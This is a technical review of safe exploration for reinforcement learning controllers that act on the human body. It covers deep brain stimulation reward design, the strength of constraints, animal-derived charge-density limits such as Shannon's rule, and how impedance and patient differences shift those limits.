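# Safe exploration with hard physical limits for reinforcement learning controllers on the human body

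## How a learning controller acts on a body, and what counts as a hard limit

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program sends a command, measures what follows, scores the result with a number called the reward, and adjusts itself so that commands with good results become more likely. The policy is the rule it learns for turning measurements into the next command. Exploration means trying commands with uncertain effects to learn from the results, and safe exploration is the problem of doing so without causing harm. It becomes a medical problem when the commands set the electrical pulses, joint torques or drug doses that a person receives.

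Several kinds of device raise this problem. Brain stimulators send pulses through implanted electrodes, and physicians use them to treat Parkinson's disease and epilepsy. Spinal stimulators work in much the same way beside the spinal cord, mostly to treat chronic pain. Muscle stimulators make weak or paralysed muscles contract. The review *Optimal control driven functional electrical stimulation* (2025) cites work on grasping, walking after spinal cord injury, and combining muscle stimulators with exoskeletons. Powered exoskeletons (worn frames with motors at the joints) and powered prostheses apply torque instead of current. Insulin pumps infuse insulin under the skin, and automatic versions adjust the dose using a glucose sensor. Anaesthetic infusion systems feed a sedative into a vein while a monitor estimates how deeply the patient is asleep.

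### One turn of the loop

Gao, Feng and colleagues built such a loop and ran it on four people with Parkinson's disease (*Offline Learning of Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation Controllers for Parkinson Disease Treatment*, 2023). Each had electrodes in the basal ganglia, deep brain structures that help control movement. Some contacts on the electrode deliver pulses, and others record the summed electrical activity of nearby neurons. That signal is on the order of microvolts, and heartbeats and movements can distort it (Marks, Piper and colleagues, *Challenges and Opportunities for Physiologically Controlled Therapy in Neural Systems*).

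The implant transmits the signal to a tablet, which calculates its strength in the beta band, roughly 13 to 35 cycles per second, where activity tends to rise in Parkinson's disease. The tablet records a value every two seconds and keeps the last ten. These ten values are the only input to the policy, a neural network that outputs a fraction between 0 and 1 of the amplitude clinicians had chosen for ordinary constant stimulation. The implant stimulates at the resulting amplitude for two seconds, the tissue responds, the tablet calculates a new beta value, and the cycle repeats.

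A designer can let the policy set both the current and the duration of a pulse. The charge per phase is the current multiplied by the duration of that phase, so 3 milliamperes for 60 microseconds delivers 0.18 microcoulombs, and doubling the duration at the same current doubles the charge. The limits that protect tissue apply to charge, so a ceiling on current alone is not enough. Gao and colleagues avoided this problem by letting the policy set only the amplitude. *In-Vivo Training for Deep Brain Stimulation* (Carter, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) lets the policy set amplitude and frequency but fixes each pulse at 150 microseconds in each direction. Its learner has so far been run only on a simulated brain.

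After each cycle the program computes the reward. In the Duke University experiment of Gao and colleagues, with *a* for the fraction of full amplitude, it was

reward = −0.3*a* if beta activity stayed below a threshold, and −1 − 0.3*a* if it did not.

Suppose full amplitude reliably keeps beta activity below the threshold, for a reward of −0.3. Cutting the amplitude to 60% gives a reward of −0.18 if beta activity stays low and −1.18 if it climbs. Looking one cycle ahead, the cut has a higher expected reward only if beta activity crosses the threshold in fewer than 12 cycles out of 100. The reward leaves out tremor, slowness of movement and the patient's own rating because the researchers could collect them only once per session. It uses beta activity as a proxy for the illness, so a policy can score well while the patient feels worse.

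The last step is the update. One network learns to predict how much reward will follow a given command, and the policy shifts towards commands with high predicted reward. Many reinforcement learners update continually while they run. Gao and colleagues updated between monthly visits, using stored recordings, and then tried two to four policies at the next visit in sessions of 5 to 20 minutes while clinical experts watched.

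### Why exploration is riskier here than in a game

A policy that always repeats its best command so far cannot discover a better one. Early in their study, Gao and colleagues therefore used a controller that picked amplitudes at random between a floor and the clinicians' setting. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Human Feedback* (2023), which describes a very similar loop, gives floors of 40% of the clinicians' maximum for one patient and 60% for three others. The floor is needed because too little stimulation is also a hazard, since it lets the symptoms return.

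A controller that tears a ligament or damages nerve tissue cannot undo the injury and try again. Much of the theory of reinforcement learning, however, assumes that the learner can eventually get from any state to any other, as it can in a game that restarts after each round. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) observe in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that this assumption fails in many practical applications, because a learner cannot recover on its own after a catastrophic action.

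Because the effects of treatment can be delayed, a learning controller can send many bad commands before the first bad measurement arrives, and then struggle to work out which of them caused it. Marks, van Rheede and colleagues note in *Principles of Physiologic Closed-Loop Controllers in Neuromodulation* that electrical energy reaches the tissue at once, but the benefit in depression and epilepsy may take weeks or months to appear. Insulin under the skin goes on acting for hours. The body also doesn't always give warning by getting gradually worse. The same tutorial describes how stimulating the hippocampus above an upper limit can worsen symptoms and set off an afterdischarge, a burst of abnormal firing that outlasts the stimulus.

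Data is also scarce. A program can play a computer game for as many rounds as its owners will pay for, but the testing times that Gao and colleagues list for all their controllers, including periods with the stimulator off, add up to only about five to eight hours per patient. Conditions also vary across those hours, because medication, activity and the disease itself change between visits.

### Command limits and body-state limits

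A command limit bounds what the device outputs, such as current, charge, torque or dose, while a body-state limit bounds what happens in the body, such as blood glucose, pain or muscle force. In *Safe Learning in Robotics*, Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) make the same distinction for robots between input constraints and state constraints. They note that engineers typically make input constraints hard but may leave state constraints soft.

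A device computes each command before sending it, so it can enforce a limit by comparing the command with the limit. If the policy outputs 3.4 milliamperes and the ceiling is 3.0, the device sends 3.0. Carter and colleagues instead built the limit into the policy's output. Their network produces numbers between −1 and 1, which the program rescales to 0–185 pulses per second and to a fixed range of amplitude, so even a badly trained network cannot produce a command outside those ranges. The *Case report* on a Parkinson's patient with the AlphaDBS stimulator describes a device that does not learn. It adjusts the current every minute between a preset minimum and maximum while keeping frequency and pulse width fixed, so the ceiling on current also limits the charge per phase.

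Commands that are each within their limit can still add up to too much. A pump allowed to give one unit of insulin every five minutes can give twelve in an hour. Some devices therefore also limit the total over a longer period. Marks and colleagues describe an epilepsy stimulator that delivers at most five treatments in a row for one detected event and then waits until the detector resets. The clinician also caps the number of stimulation episodes per day. These are still command limits, because the device can check them from its own log.

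A device can't check a body-state limit this way, so it has to predict the effect of a command or measure it afterwards. A safety filter (a separate component that checks each command and changes or blocks it) is only as good as its prediction. Measurements can also mislead. Some spinal stimulators record the electrical response of the nerve fibres they excite and adjust the current to keep that response steady. Marks and colleagues explain that when the patient moves and the electrodes end up further from the spinal cord, the same recorded response corresponds to more active fibres. Researchers are still looking for a signal of pain that a device could measure directly.

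A controller can respect its command limits and still leave the body in a bad state. In *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease*, a study of stimulators that follow preset thresholds and do not learn, one patient's current adapted properly between 2.2 and 2.7 milliamperes on the left side of the brain. But tremor returned at the lower limit, especially before the next dose of medication, so the clinicians raised that limit. In 6 of the 16 hemispheres, stimulation was stuck at one of its limits at the first follow-up visit. Every command in those cases was permissible, but the limits did not match how the patients' bodies behaved.

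### Three strengths of constraint

Brunke and colleagues also sort constraints by how firmly they hold. Let *c*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) be a cost that depends on the state of the body *s* and the command *a* at step *t*, let *d* be the highest cost that anyone is willing to accept at one step, and let *D* be a budget for the whole run. The constraint can then hold

- at every step: *c*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) ≤ *d* for all *t*;
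- with a stated probability: Pr[*c*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) ≤ *d*] ≥ *p* for all *t*;
- in expectation: E[Σₜ *c*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)] ≤ *D*.

A constraint is a hard limit only if it holds at every step. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) gives a cap on each drug dose and a cap on motor torque as examples. It also reports that research on safe reinforcement learning mostly constrains expected cost instead. Maximising expected reward while keeping expected cost within a budget is called a constrained Markov decision process.

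Constraints on expected cost are popular because expected cost has the same mathematical form as expected reward. A programmer can therefore train the policy on *r* − λ*c*, raising the weight λ while the expected cost exceeds its limit and lowering it while the cost is below the limit. This works well in a simulator, but with a patient, λ rises after the harm has occurred.

An insulin pump shows how much the three strengths of constraint can differ. Suppose that its sensor reads glucose every five minutes, 288 times a day, and that the constraint allows an expected 3 readings per day below 3.0 millimoles per litre, a dangerously low level. Policy A produces no low readings on 29 days out of 30, but on the thirtieth it produces 60 in a row, which is five hours. Policy B produces two low readings every day. Both policies have an expected 2 low readings per day, so both satisfy the constraint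 in expectation, but both break the hard limit. The expected number doesn't distinguish between them, even though five hours at that level can kill and ten minutes usually will not.

Stating the requirement as a probability does not necessarily help. If each day must be free of low readings with probability at least 0.95, policy A passes (29 days in 30 is 96.7%) and policy B fails. The period the probability covers also matters. A loop that acts every two seconds takes 1,800 steps an hour, so a guarantee of 99.9% per step allows 1.8 violations an hour on average. If violations were independent, only about one hour in six would have none.

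Limiting the expected number of unsafe steps can still limit the chance that any occur. Wachi and colleagues, who set out seven formulations of the constraint, use the fact that the probability of at least one unsafe step never exceeds the expected number. A budget of 0.01 unsafe steps per day therefore guarantees at least a 99% chance of a day without any. Budgets above 1, like the one for the pump, don't guarantee any minimum chance of a safe day.

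A penalty in the reward with no budget is weaker than all of these. Carter and colleagues use one for the side effects of high-frequency stimulation, which include nausea and a weakened voice. They set its weight after some trial and error, and nothing prevents the policy from choosing stimulation that incurs it.

### Four places where learning can happen

The least risky place to train a controller is a simulator, where equations stand in for the patient. Carter and colleagues trained for at most 5,000 steps of a tenth of a second, a little over eight minutes of simulated activity, on a model with ten neurons for each brain region. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning Controller for Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease* (2025) also used a simulated brain, yet concludes that its results support the clinical viability of the approach. That conclusion is too strong, because a simulator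 can expose a bad policy but cannot reveal a reaction that its equations leave out. Such reactions would show up in the first real patient, when the trained policy is moved from the simulator to a body, a step called sim-to-real transfer.

A controller can also learn from recorded data, without trying new commands on anyone. Gao and colleagues use this method, called offline reinforcement learning, and write that it guarantees the safety of the learning process. That is true of the computation, but some of the recordings came from delivering random amplitudes to the patients themselves, and each new policy was then used on a patient at the next visit. The offline method is still an improvement, because the remaining exploration is rarer and happens in supervised sessions.

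A third source is other patients. Makers of the epilepsy stimulator collect recordings from many implants, and Marks and colleagues describe how researchers could use the pooled data to improve the control policy and send the new version back to the devices. Pooling eases the shortage of data but requires assuming that people respond alike. Gao and colleagues kept a separate store of recordings for each participant.

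Finally, the policy can learn on the patient who uses it. In *Fine-tuning Myoelectric Control through Reinforcement Learning in a Game Environment* (2024), 15 people controlled a music game with signals from their arm muscles. The researchers first trained a policy for each person on labelled examples and then tuned it by reinforcement learning on that person's play. A wrong output lost the player points but moved no motor. The person also learns during play, a difficulty that carries over to devices that do move motors. To separate the person's learning from the policy's, the researchers had participants play once more with the original policy at the end. Carter and colleagues hope to continue training their stimulator in living patients, where a wrong output would send a pulse to the brain.

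Much of the evidence from living bodies comes from Bayesian optimisation, a close relative of reinforcement learning that chooses one setting at a time. A statistical model predicts how well each untried setting would work and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. The program proposes a setting, the device applies it for a while, someone or something scores the result, and the program updates the model with the score. Safe Bayesian optimisation starts from settings known to be safe and tries a new one only when the model predicts that it is safe. The method suits clinics because it can work with few trials and leaves time for a clinician to look at each proposal. However, it usually finds a good fixed setting, so its successes are weaker evidence about a policy that changes the current every two seconds with nobody checking.

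## Animal experiments behind the limits on charge and current

The limits on charge in today's stimulators come mostly from animal experiments without learning controllers. Researchers chose a pulse, repeated it for hours and then examined the tissue for damage. The resulting command limit stands in for a body-state limit, that no neurons should die. The device cannot measure whether neurons are dying, so a policy that begins to injure tissue while exploring gets no signal of the injury, and the patient's safety depends on the command limit being correct.

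### How stimulation injures tissue

Electrons carry the current in a metal electrode, and ions carry it in tissue. Where the two meet, some charge collects on the surface, as on a capacitor, and some crosses through chemical reactions. Many of these reactions run backwards if the current soon reverses. If the voltage at the surface climbs too high, irreversible reactions begin, typically starting with the splitting of water, according to *Electrochemical and electrophysiological considerations for clinical high channel count neural interfaces*. Gas and changes in acidity can then harm nearby cells, and a platinum electrode may start to dissolve.

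Stimulators therefore send each pulse in two phases, with the second removing the charge that the first delivered. *Selection of stimulus parameters for deep brain stimulation* (Kuncel and Grill, 2004) reports that this charge balance makes corrosion and tissue damage less likely. An imperfect balance leaves a steady current in one direction, equal to the difference in charge between the phases multiplied by the pulse rate. For example, a 1% error on a phase of 1.8 microcoulombs, at 130 pulses per second, leaves 2.3 microamperes. Because the current depends on the pulse rate, a policy that sets only the rate can still affect it.

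Balanced pulses can corrode the electrode if the charge is too high. *Imbalanced Biphasic Electrical Stimulation* cites earlier work on muscle at 50 pulses per second, in which one-way pulses had to stay below 20 microcoulombs per square centimetre to avoid damaging the muscle. Balanced pulses could reach 40 before the electrode began to corrode. The researchers therefore proposed a slightly unbalanced pulse that both the muscle and the electrode might tolerate.

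Overexcitation is the other main suspected cause of damage. Neurons that fire for hours at the stimulator's pace may become exhausted or release toxic amounts of their chemical messengers. Evidence for this comes from cats, in which ordinary electrodes and capacitor electrodes, which are meant to avoid chemical reactions, caused similar damage to the cortex. But *Safety of long-term electrical peripheral nerve stimulation* (2019) adds that the waveform was ideal for the ordinary electrodes, which may have kept their chemical effects small. *Non-clinical and Pre-clinical Testing to Demonstrate Safety of the Barostim Neo Electrode* supports the chemical explanation. Its coated electrodes, made to stimulate pressure sensors at the carotid artery, caused no stimulation damage in animals at densities of up to 255 microcoulombs per square centimetre. Shannon's rule, explained below, puts the threshold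 for an uncoated electrode 1 millimetre wide at about 90. However, the artery's tolerance is weak evidence about the effects of overexcitation in the cortex.

Case Western Reserve University's teaching pages on nerve stimulation describe the mechanism of injury as unknown, and heating as an unlikely cause under the conditions in which most neural prostheses work. Heating may matter at higher currents. Hardian, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-dependent cortical injury thresholds in high-frequency transcortical electrical stimulation*, studied the short, strong bursts that surgeons use to check motor pathways during brain operations. They placed platinum discs on the cortex of rats and sent trains of five one-way pulses at 500 per second. Two groups received the same total charge, one at 50 milliamperes for 0.2 milliseconds per pulse and the other at 20 milliamperes for 0.5 milliseconds.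 The lesions averaged 209 micrometres deep at 50 milliamperes and 125 micrometres at 20. Heat rises with the square of the current, so the result is consistent with injury from heating, but each group had only four rats and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.25).

### From cat cortex to a formula

McCreery, Agnew and colleagues (1990), in *Charge density and charge per phase as cofactors in neural injury*, implanted platinum electrodes of 0.002 to 0.5 square centimetres over the parietal cortex of adult cats. Ten days later they pulsed the electrodes continuously for seven hours at 50 pulses a second, or 1.26 million pulses in total, using balanced pulses of 400 microseconds per phase. They found that charge density and charge per phase jointly determine the threshold for neural injury, over a range of at least 10 to 800 microcoulombs per square centimetre for charge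 density and at least 0.05 to 5 microcoulombs for charge per phase.

Limiting only charge or only charge density is not enough. At a density of 30 microcoulombs per square centimetre, the smallest of those electrodes delivers 0.06 microcoulombs, while the largest delivers 15 and drives current through far more tissue. A charge of 1 microcoulomb gives a density of 500 microcoulombs per square centimetre on the smallest electrode and 2 on the largest.

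Shannon (1992), in *A model of safe levels for electrical stimulation*, turned such results into a formula. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the boundary between harmless and damaging pulses is roughly a straight line sloping downwards:

log *D* = *k* − log *Q*

Here *D* is the charge density in microcoulombs per square centimetre, *Q* is the charge per phase in microcoulombs, and the logarithms are to base 10. Moving log *Q* to the left gives log(*DQ*) = *k*, or *DQ* = 10ᵏ. Halving the density therefore makes room for twice the charge. Since *D* is *Q* divided by the electrode's area *A*, the largest permissible charge is

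*Q*ₘₐₓ = √(*A* × 10ᵏ).

An electrode with four times the area may carry only twice the charge, whereas a cap on charge density alone would allow four times as much.

The constant *k* sets the position of the line. *NeurostimML* (Li, Frederick and colleagues, 2024) gives 1.5 to 2.0 as the accepted range and 1.85 as a common choice. Raising *k* from 1.5 to 2.0 increases the permissible charge by 78%. The 2019 review of peripheral nerve stimulation prints the formula in nanocoulombs with the same values of *k*, so a programmer who copied it would set the charge limit a thousand times too low.

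A safety filter needs the rule as a ceiling on current. *Postsurgical Pathologies Associated with Intradural Electrical Stimulation in the Central Nervous System* rewrites it for a round contact of diameter *d* and a phase of duration *T*:

*I* = (*d* / 2*T*) × √(π × 10ᵏ).

Each time the policy picks a new duration, the filter has to calculate a new ceiling.

### What the limit allows in a brain stimulator

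For deep brain stimulation, the US Food and Drug Administration approved an upper limit of 30 microcoulombs per square centimetre on contacts of 0.06 square centimetres. Kuncel and Grill trace this limit to pooled animal results, including those from the cats. It corresponds to the largest charge that stayed outside the damaging region for a contact of that size.

The contact reaches the limit at 30 × 0.06 = 1.8 microcoulombs per phase. The maximum current depends on how long the phase lasts.

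| Pulse on a contact of 0.06 cm² | Charge per phase (µC) | Charge density (µC/cm²) | *k* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 mA for 60 µs | 0.18 | 3 | −0.27 |
| 3 mA for 450 µs | 1.35 | 22.5 | 1.48 |
| 4 mA for 450 µs | 1.8 | 30 | 1.73 |
| 30 mA for 60 µs | 1.8 | 30 | 1.73 |

An amplitude cap of 5 milliamperes therefore keeps the charge well below the limit for 60-microsecond pulses but allows it to go above the limit for 450-microsecond pulses. The value of *k* at the limit, log(30 × 1.8) = 1.73, also falls inside the disputed range. Shannon's rule would limit this contact to about 23 microcoulombs per square centimetre with *k* at 1.5 and 41 with *k* at 2.0.

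Kuncel and Grill counted 25,480 combinations of voltage, pulse duration and frequency on two older Medtronic stimulators. Only 12,964 stayed within the density limit, assuming an electrical impedance of 500 ohms, though impedance varies between patients. A policy that chose among all the combinations at random would exceed the limit on about half of its trials.

Learning could also push a policy towards the limit. The current needed to excite a nerve fibre falls as the pulse gets longer, but the charge needed rises in proportion to *T* + *T*c, where *T* is the pulse duration and *T*c, the chronaxie, is a constant of the fibre. Kuncel and Grill cite chronaxie estimates of about 65 to 75 microseconds for the fibres that matter in tremor. With *T*c at 70 microseconds, stretching a pulse from 60 to 450 microseconds cuts the necessary current by almost half and quadruples the necessary charge.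 If the reward penalises amplitude, as Gao and colleagues' does, a policy free to set the duration would get more reward by choosing longer pulses that carry more charge. To prevent this, a designer would have to penalise charge instead.

Short pulses carry risk too. At a fixed charge, the energy deposited in tissue is inversely proportional to the pulse's duration, so the 30-milliampere pulse in the table deposits 7.5 times as much energy as the 4-milliampere one, although both have the same *k*. If Hardian and colleagues are right about energy, a filter that checks only charge would miss this difference.

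### What the rule leaves out

Shannon wrote that a fuller model would include pulse rate, pulse duration, the proportion of time the stimulator is on, and total exposure. Li and colleagues tested how well the rule predicts tissue damage without these factors, using 385 combinations of stimulation settings from 58 studies. About half of the combinations had damaged tissue. The rule's best accuracy was 64%, compared with 50% for guessing. With *k* at 1.85, it classed roughly two-thirds of the damaging settings as safe. Average charge density hardly differed between the groups, at 248 microcoulombs per square centimetre for damaging settings and 239 for harmless ones.

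These figures suggest that a value of *k* below the line is weak evidence of safety when a device is used under different conditions from the original cat experiments. It doesn't follow that two-thirds of the settings used in clinics are dangerous, because many of the experiments used extreme settings or unusual electrodes, and the average densities are about eight times the limit for brain stimulators.

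The clearest omission is how long and how often the tissue is stimulated. In rats studied by Hardian and colleagues, ten trains of 50-milliampere pulses left no visible lesion, while a hundred trains of the same pulses left lesions averaging 209 micrometres, although *k* was about 3.5 in both groups. Case Western Reserve University reports that, at the lower intensities used in therapy, peripheral nerve tolerates continuous stimulation at 20 pulses per second, or 50 pulses per second with the stimulator off half the time, even when every large fibre fires. Kuncel and Grill raise the same objection to the limit for brain stimulators, because the underlying experiments used much lower frequencies than the 130 to 185 pulses per second common in treatment, and an earlier animal study had found that the damage threshold depends on frequency.

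Kuncel and Grill also point out that charge density is an average over the contact. Current is concentrated near the edge, where metal meets insulation, and in their model about a quarter of the surface had a charge density above the average. Post-mortem studies of patients found little damage, but the settings were well under the limit, so these studies don't show whether the limit itself is safe. Kuncel and Grill call 30 microcoulombs per square centimetre a liberal estimate.

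Shannon's rule allows far too much charge on very small electrodes. For contacts under 2,000 square micrometres, Li and colleagues cite a separate threshold of 4 nanocoulombs per phase, based on damage in cats at levels the rule had classed as safe. With *k* at 1.85, the rule would allow about 38 nanocoulombs on a 2,000-square-micrometre contact. *Amplitude- and frequency-dependent activation of layer II/III neurons by intracortical microstimulation* (2023) reports that restoring sensation or movement takes 3 to 10 nanocoulombs, so some useful settings exceed the 4-nanocoulomb threshold.

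Elsewhere the rule may be too strict. In the cochlea, stimulation above 100 microcoulombs per square centimetre did not reduce auditory nerve function, though it corroded the platinum and left particles of it in the surrounding tissue. *Overcoming failure* (2025) notes this in arguing that each region of the body needs its own limits. The limit also depends on the metal: *Chronic Auditory-Nerve Implant Enhances Brainstem Phase Locking to Electric Pulse Trains* (2025) gives a safe capacity of 100 to 200 microcoulombs per square centimetre for platinum and at least 1,000 for iridium oxide. Those figures concern reactions at the electrode, so a better coating raises them without making neurons any more tolerant of forced firing.

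Researchers have tried to replace the rule in two ways. *A universal model of electrochemical safety limits in vivo for electrophysiological stimulation* (Vatsyayan and Dayeh, 2022) starts from the chemistry and accounts for the contacts' material, size and spacing. Li and colleagues point out that this model has no term for frequency or for charge that accumulates over time. Their own replacement is a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It uses 13 features, including the waveform, the pulse rate and the charge delivered per day, and it correctly classified 88% of 77 held-out settings.

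That is a large improvement, but the program isn't ready to serve as a hard limit. It missed only one of the 33 damaging settings in the test, but with so few cases the true miss rate could be above one in ten. Li and colleagues also split the settings at random, so results from the same laboratory could appear in both the training and the test set. In a later check on 27 new settings, only five of them damaging, the program was 85% accurate. An exploring policy would need predictions for settings that no laboratory has tried, where a program trained on past experiments is least reliable.

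The definition of damage may change too. The original studies looked for injury by examining tissue under a microscope after the animals died. *Spatial Transcriptomics as a Novel Approach to Redefine Electrical Stimulation Safety* proposes mapping gene activity across the tissue instead, which could reveal reactions in cells that still look healthy. A limit based on these data might be lower than Shannon's.

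### Patterns that a learner might invent

McCreery and colleagues used steady trains of identical pulses, but nothing restricts a policy to such trains. It might learn to use irregular bursts, or several contacts together, if these suppress a symptom better. Shannon's rule would not reveal any added danger from these patterns, because it accounts for only one pulse on one electrode.

Ten pulses spread over a second have the same *k* as a burst of ten in a fiftieth of a second. The burst gives neurons far less time to recover, and the cat experiments cannot show whether that matters. The experiments also do not cover long use. A brain stimulator running at 130 pulses per second passes the cats' 1.26 million pulses in 2.7 hours.

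A designer could also cap the charge delivered per day, which Li and colleagues found to be among the most informative features in their database. Damaging settings delivered a median of 0.7 coulombs per day and harmless ones a median of 0.1, but the harmless ones ranged up to 7.6. Ordinary brain stimulation at 3 milliamperes, 60 microseconds and 130 pulses per second delivers about 2 coulombs per day. A single cap for all devices would therefore either forbid ordinary treatment or permit many settings that have injured animals, so the cap has to be based on experience with the particular electrode and target.

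Electrode contacts that are each within the limits can exceed them when they pulse together. Suppose two neighbouring contacts on a brain electrode each deliver 1.8 microcoulombs at the same moment, which puts each exactly at the density limit, with a *k* of 1.73. If the tissue between them responds as it would to one electrode of twice the size, the charge is 3.6 microcoulombs at the same density, and *k* rises to log(30 × 3.6) = 2.03, above the accepted range. In general, *n* equal contacts pulsing together add log *n* to *k*, which is 1.2 for sixteen contacts. This approximation is pessimistic because contacts further apart affect separate tissue, but a filter that checks contacts one by one would miss even the worst case.

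Experiments with many electrodes have tested only small charges. Case Western Reserve University's *Charge, Charge Density and Neural Damage* charts studies in which 16 electrodes on the cortex pulsed simultaneously or in turn, at 1.8 to 15 nanocoulombs each. These charges are less than a hundredth of what a brain stimulator's contact may deliver. Some engineers add limits that apply across electrodes. In *Fuzzing the brain*, Downing, Peng and colleagues (2026) check total current and the number of active electrodes as well as the charge on each.

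The safest course is to restrict the policy to the kind of pattern tested in the animal experiments, with balanced pulses of fixed shape, a maximum rate and a fixed set of contacts. This rules out some treatments that a learner might have discovered. A designer who wants to search more widely needs animal experiments on the new patterns, because slow damage would not show up in a few good sessions with patients.

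### Harm far below the damage limit

Ordinary treatment stays well below the charge density limit of 30 microcoulombs per square centimetre. *Acute unilateral DBS of the basolateral amygdala does not affect motricity* (2026) cites averages of 7.2 for Parkinson's disease and 8.3 for essential tremor. A policy could raise the charge about fourfold before reaching the limit, but many patients would suffer long before then.

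Seizures are the most serious example. The same study, on rats, limited its currents to 100 microamperes because earlier researchers had seen epilepsy-like afterdischarges above 150 microamperes in that part of the brain. With the study's contact area of 0.07 square millimetres and 90-microsecond pulses, 150 microamperes gives a charge density of about 19 microcoulombs per square centimetre and a *k* of −0.58. Shannon's rule would allow roughly sixteen times as much charge. In a pilot test, rats cried out at 400 microamperes, where *k* was only about 0.3.

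Pain and seizures depend on which neurons the current reaches, which the charge on the contact doesn't determine. Marks and colleagues warn that a device's range can include doses that are painful or that activate areas outside the target, even though its maker has capped charge density to protect tissue. A clinician therefore has to find a second, lower limit for each patient, because side-effect thresholds differ between people.

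Stimulation within that lower limit still needs supervision. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (2026) reviews five people who received stimulation in the cortex for 2 to 10 years, with more than 170 million pulses in all. On 53 occasions a sensation continued after the pulses had stopped. Most lasted less than ten seconds, the longest lasted about nine and a half minutes, and none was painful or needed treatment. But the stimulation took place in supervised sessions totalling 623 hours, with preset limits and stopping rules, and the review concludes that these results do not establish a safe exposure for continuous use at home.

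## How patients differ and change over time

People differ in almost every quantity that determines their own limit, and each person also changes over hours, months and years. Most of the evidence comes from measurements during treatment or short tests, in which clinicians or fixed programs chose the commands. These studies show typical variation well but are poor at finding the most sensitive patients, whom a hard limit must also protect. If one patient in 50 reacts badly to half the usual current, a study of 20 people has about a two-in-three chance of including no such patient.

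### Impedance, and why the unit of a limit matters

Impedance is the opposition that an electrode and the surrounding tissue present to current, measured in ohms. Satzer, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Brain Stimulation Impedance Decreases Over Time*, found that impedance fell in patients with Parkinson's disease or essential tremor even when their stimulator settings had stayed the same for at least six months. Olson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *Local anatomy, stimulation site, and time alter directional deep brain stimulation impedances*, measured 31 patients with directional electrodes, whose contacts each face one side of the lead. Impedance depended on the anatomy around the contact, the site of stimulation and time.

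Cochlear implants, which stimulate the hearing nerve from inside the inner ear, show a different pattern. *Cochlear Implant Electrode Impedance as Potential Biomarker for Residual Hearing* reports the lowest impedance just after insertion and the highest a month later. Impedance then drifted back towards its starting value at contacts deep in the cochlea, but settled at higher values near the entrance. The interquartile range (the span of the middle half of values) grew from 1.2 kilohms at surgery to 1.9 kilohms after two years. *Long-Term Impedance Trends Over 10 Years Following Cochlear Implantation* adds that even minor changes in impedance can alter how much current the implant needs and may require a clinician to reprogram it.

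How much this matters for safety depends on what the stimulator holds constant. Some older brain stimulators hold the voltage constant, so the current is the voltage divided by the impedance. At 3 volts, a fall from 1,000 to 500 ohms doubles the current from 3 to 6 milliamperes and doubles the charge per phase. The table shows the effect on a contact of 0.06 square centimetres, for which the approved limit is 30 microcoulombs per square centimetre.

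| 3-volt pulse | Impedance (ohms) | Current (mA) | Charge per phase (µC) | Charge density (µC/cm²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 µs | 1,000 | 3 | 0.18 | 3 |
| 60 µs | 500 | 6 | 0.36 | 6 |
| 450 µs | 1,000 | 3 | 1.35 | 22.5 |
| 450 µs | 500 | 6 | 2.70 | 45 |

The 450-microsecond setting is within the limit when a clinician programs it but well over the limit once the impedance has halved, even though the settings have not changed. A safety filter that checked only the voltage would miss this. The halving is only an illustration, and a real change may be smaller.

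A current-controlled stimulator avoids the problem by adjusting its voltage to keep the current constant. It can still deliver too little current when impedance rises. Three milliamperes through 2,000 ohms takes 6 volts, and a device that can supply only 4 will deliver 2 milliamperes. That is unlikely to injure tissue, but symptoms may return, and a learning policy that records the commanded 3 milliamperes will attribute the effects of 2 milliamperes to 3. The device should therefore record the current it delivered.

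A command limit in the right physical unit holds for every patient. The device can enforce a ceiling of 1.8 microcoulombs per phase without any data about the patient, whereas a ceiling in volts permits a different charge in each patient. (Doubts about Shannon's rule leave open whether 1.8 microcoulombs is safe.) Enforcing a body-state limit such as "no muscle cramps" requires information about how the individual patient's muscles respond to each command. That information can come only from that patient or from assuming that other patients are similar.

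### The current at which side effects begin

Clinicians who program a brain stimulator usually raise the current until symptoms ease, then keep raising it until side effects appear. The range between these two current levels is the therapeutic window. Even within one patient, it varies with the electrode contact and the direction of the current.

In *DBS-evoked cortical responses index optimal contact orientations and motor outcomes*, 20 patients reported 64 side effects, most often dizziness, muscle contractions and trouble speaking. Contacts facing the best direction for the patient had a window of 1 to 2 milliamperes in which the current relieved symptoms without causing side effects. Among contacts facing the front of the head, 54% had no such window. A policy that can choose the contact could therefore eliminate this window by switching direction, without raising the current.

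*Directional deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus* tested 14 subthalamic nuclei, the brain structures that surgeons most often target in Parkinson's disease. Contraction of the face or hand muscles set the upper threshold in 11 of them. Steering the current in one direction instead of all around changed the window by −100% to +440%, and both extremes occurred at the same level of one patient's left electrode. On another patient's right electrode, the best direction widened the window by only 9%, so a single rule about direction would not work equally well for both patients.

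Scans explain some of this variation. *Analysis of patient-specific stimulation with segmented leads in the subthalamic nucleus* used a model to estimate how far activation spread in nine patients. Side effects generally began when activation crossed the edge of the nucleus, especially into the neighbouring bundle of fibres that controls muscles. But three patients had no side effects when stimulated in the best direction, even though activation reached about a millimetre beyond the edge. A limit based on anatomy alone would have been too strict for them, and nine patients are too few to rule out that it would be too loose for others.

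The window also depends on pulse length. *Pulse duration settings in subthalamic stimulation for Parkinson's disease* (2017) compared pulses of 30 and 60 microseconds in 15 patients and found a significantly larger window with the shorter ones, with no loss of benefit. Part of that gain may come from measuring the window in milliamperes. Shorter pulses need more current, so both thresholds rise and the gap between them widens. If both thresholds followed the formula in the previous section with a chronaxie of 70 microseconds, the window would be 54% wider in milliamperes but 23% narrower in microcoulombs.

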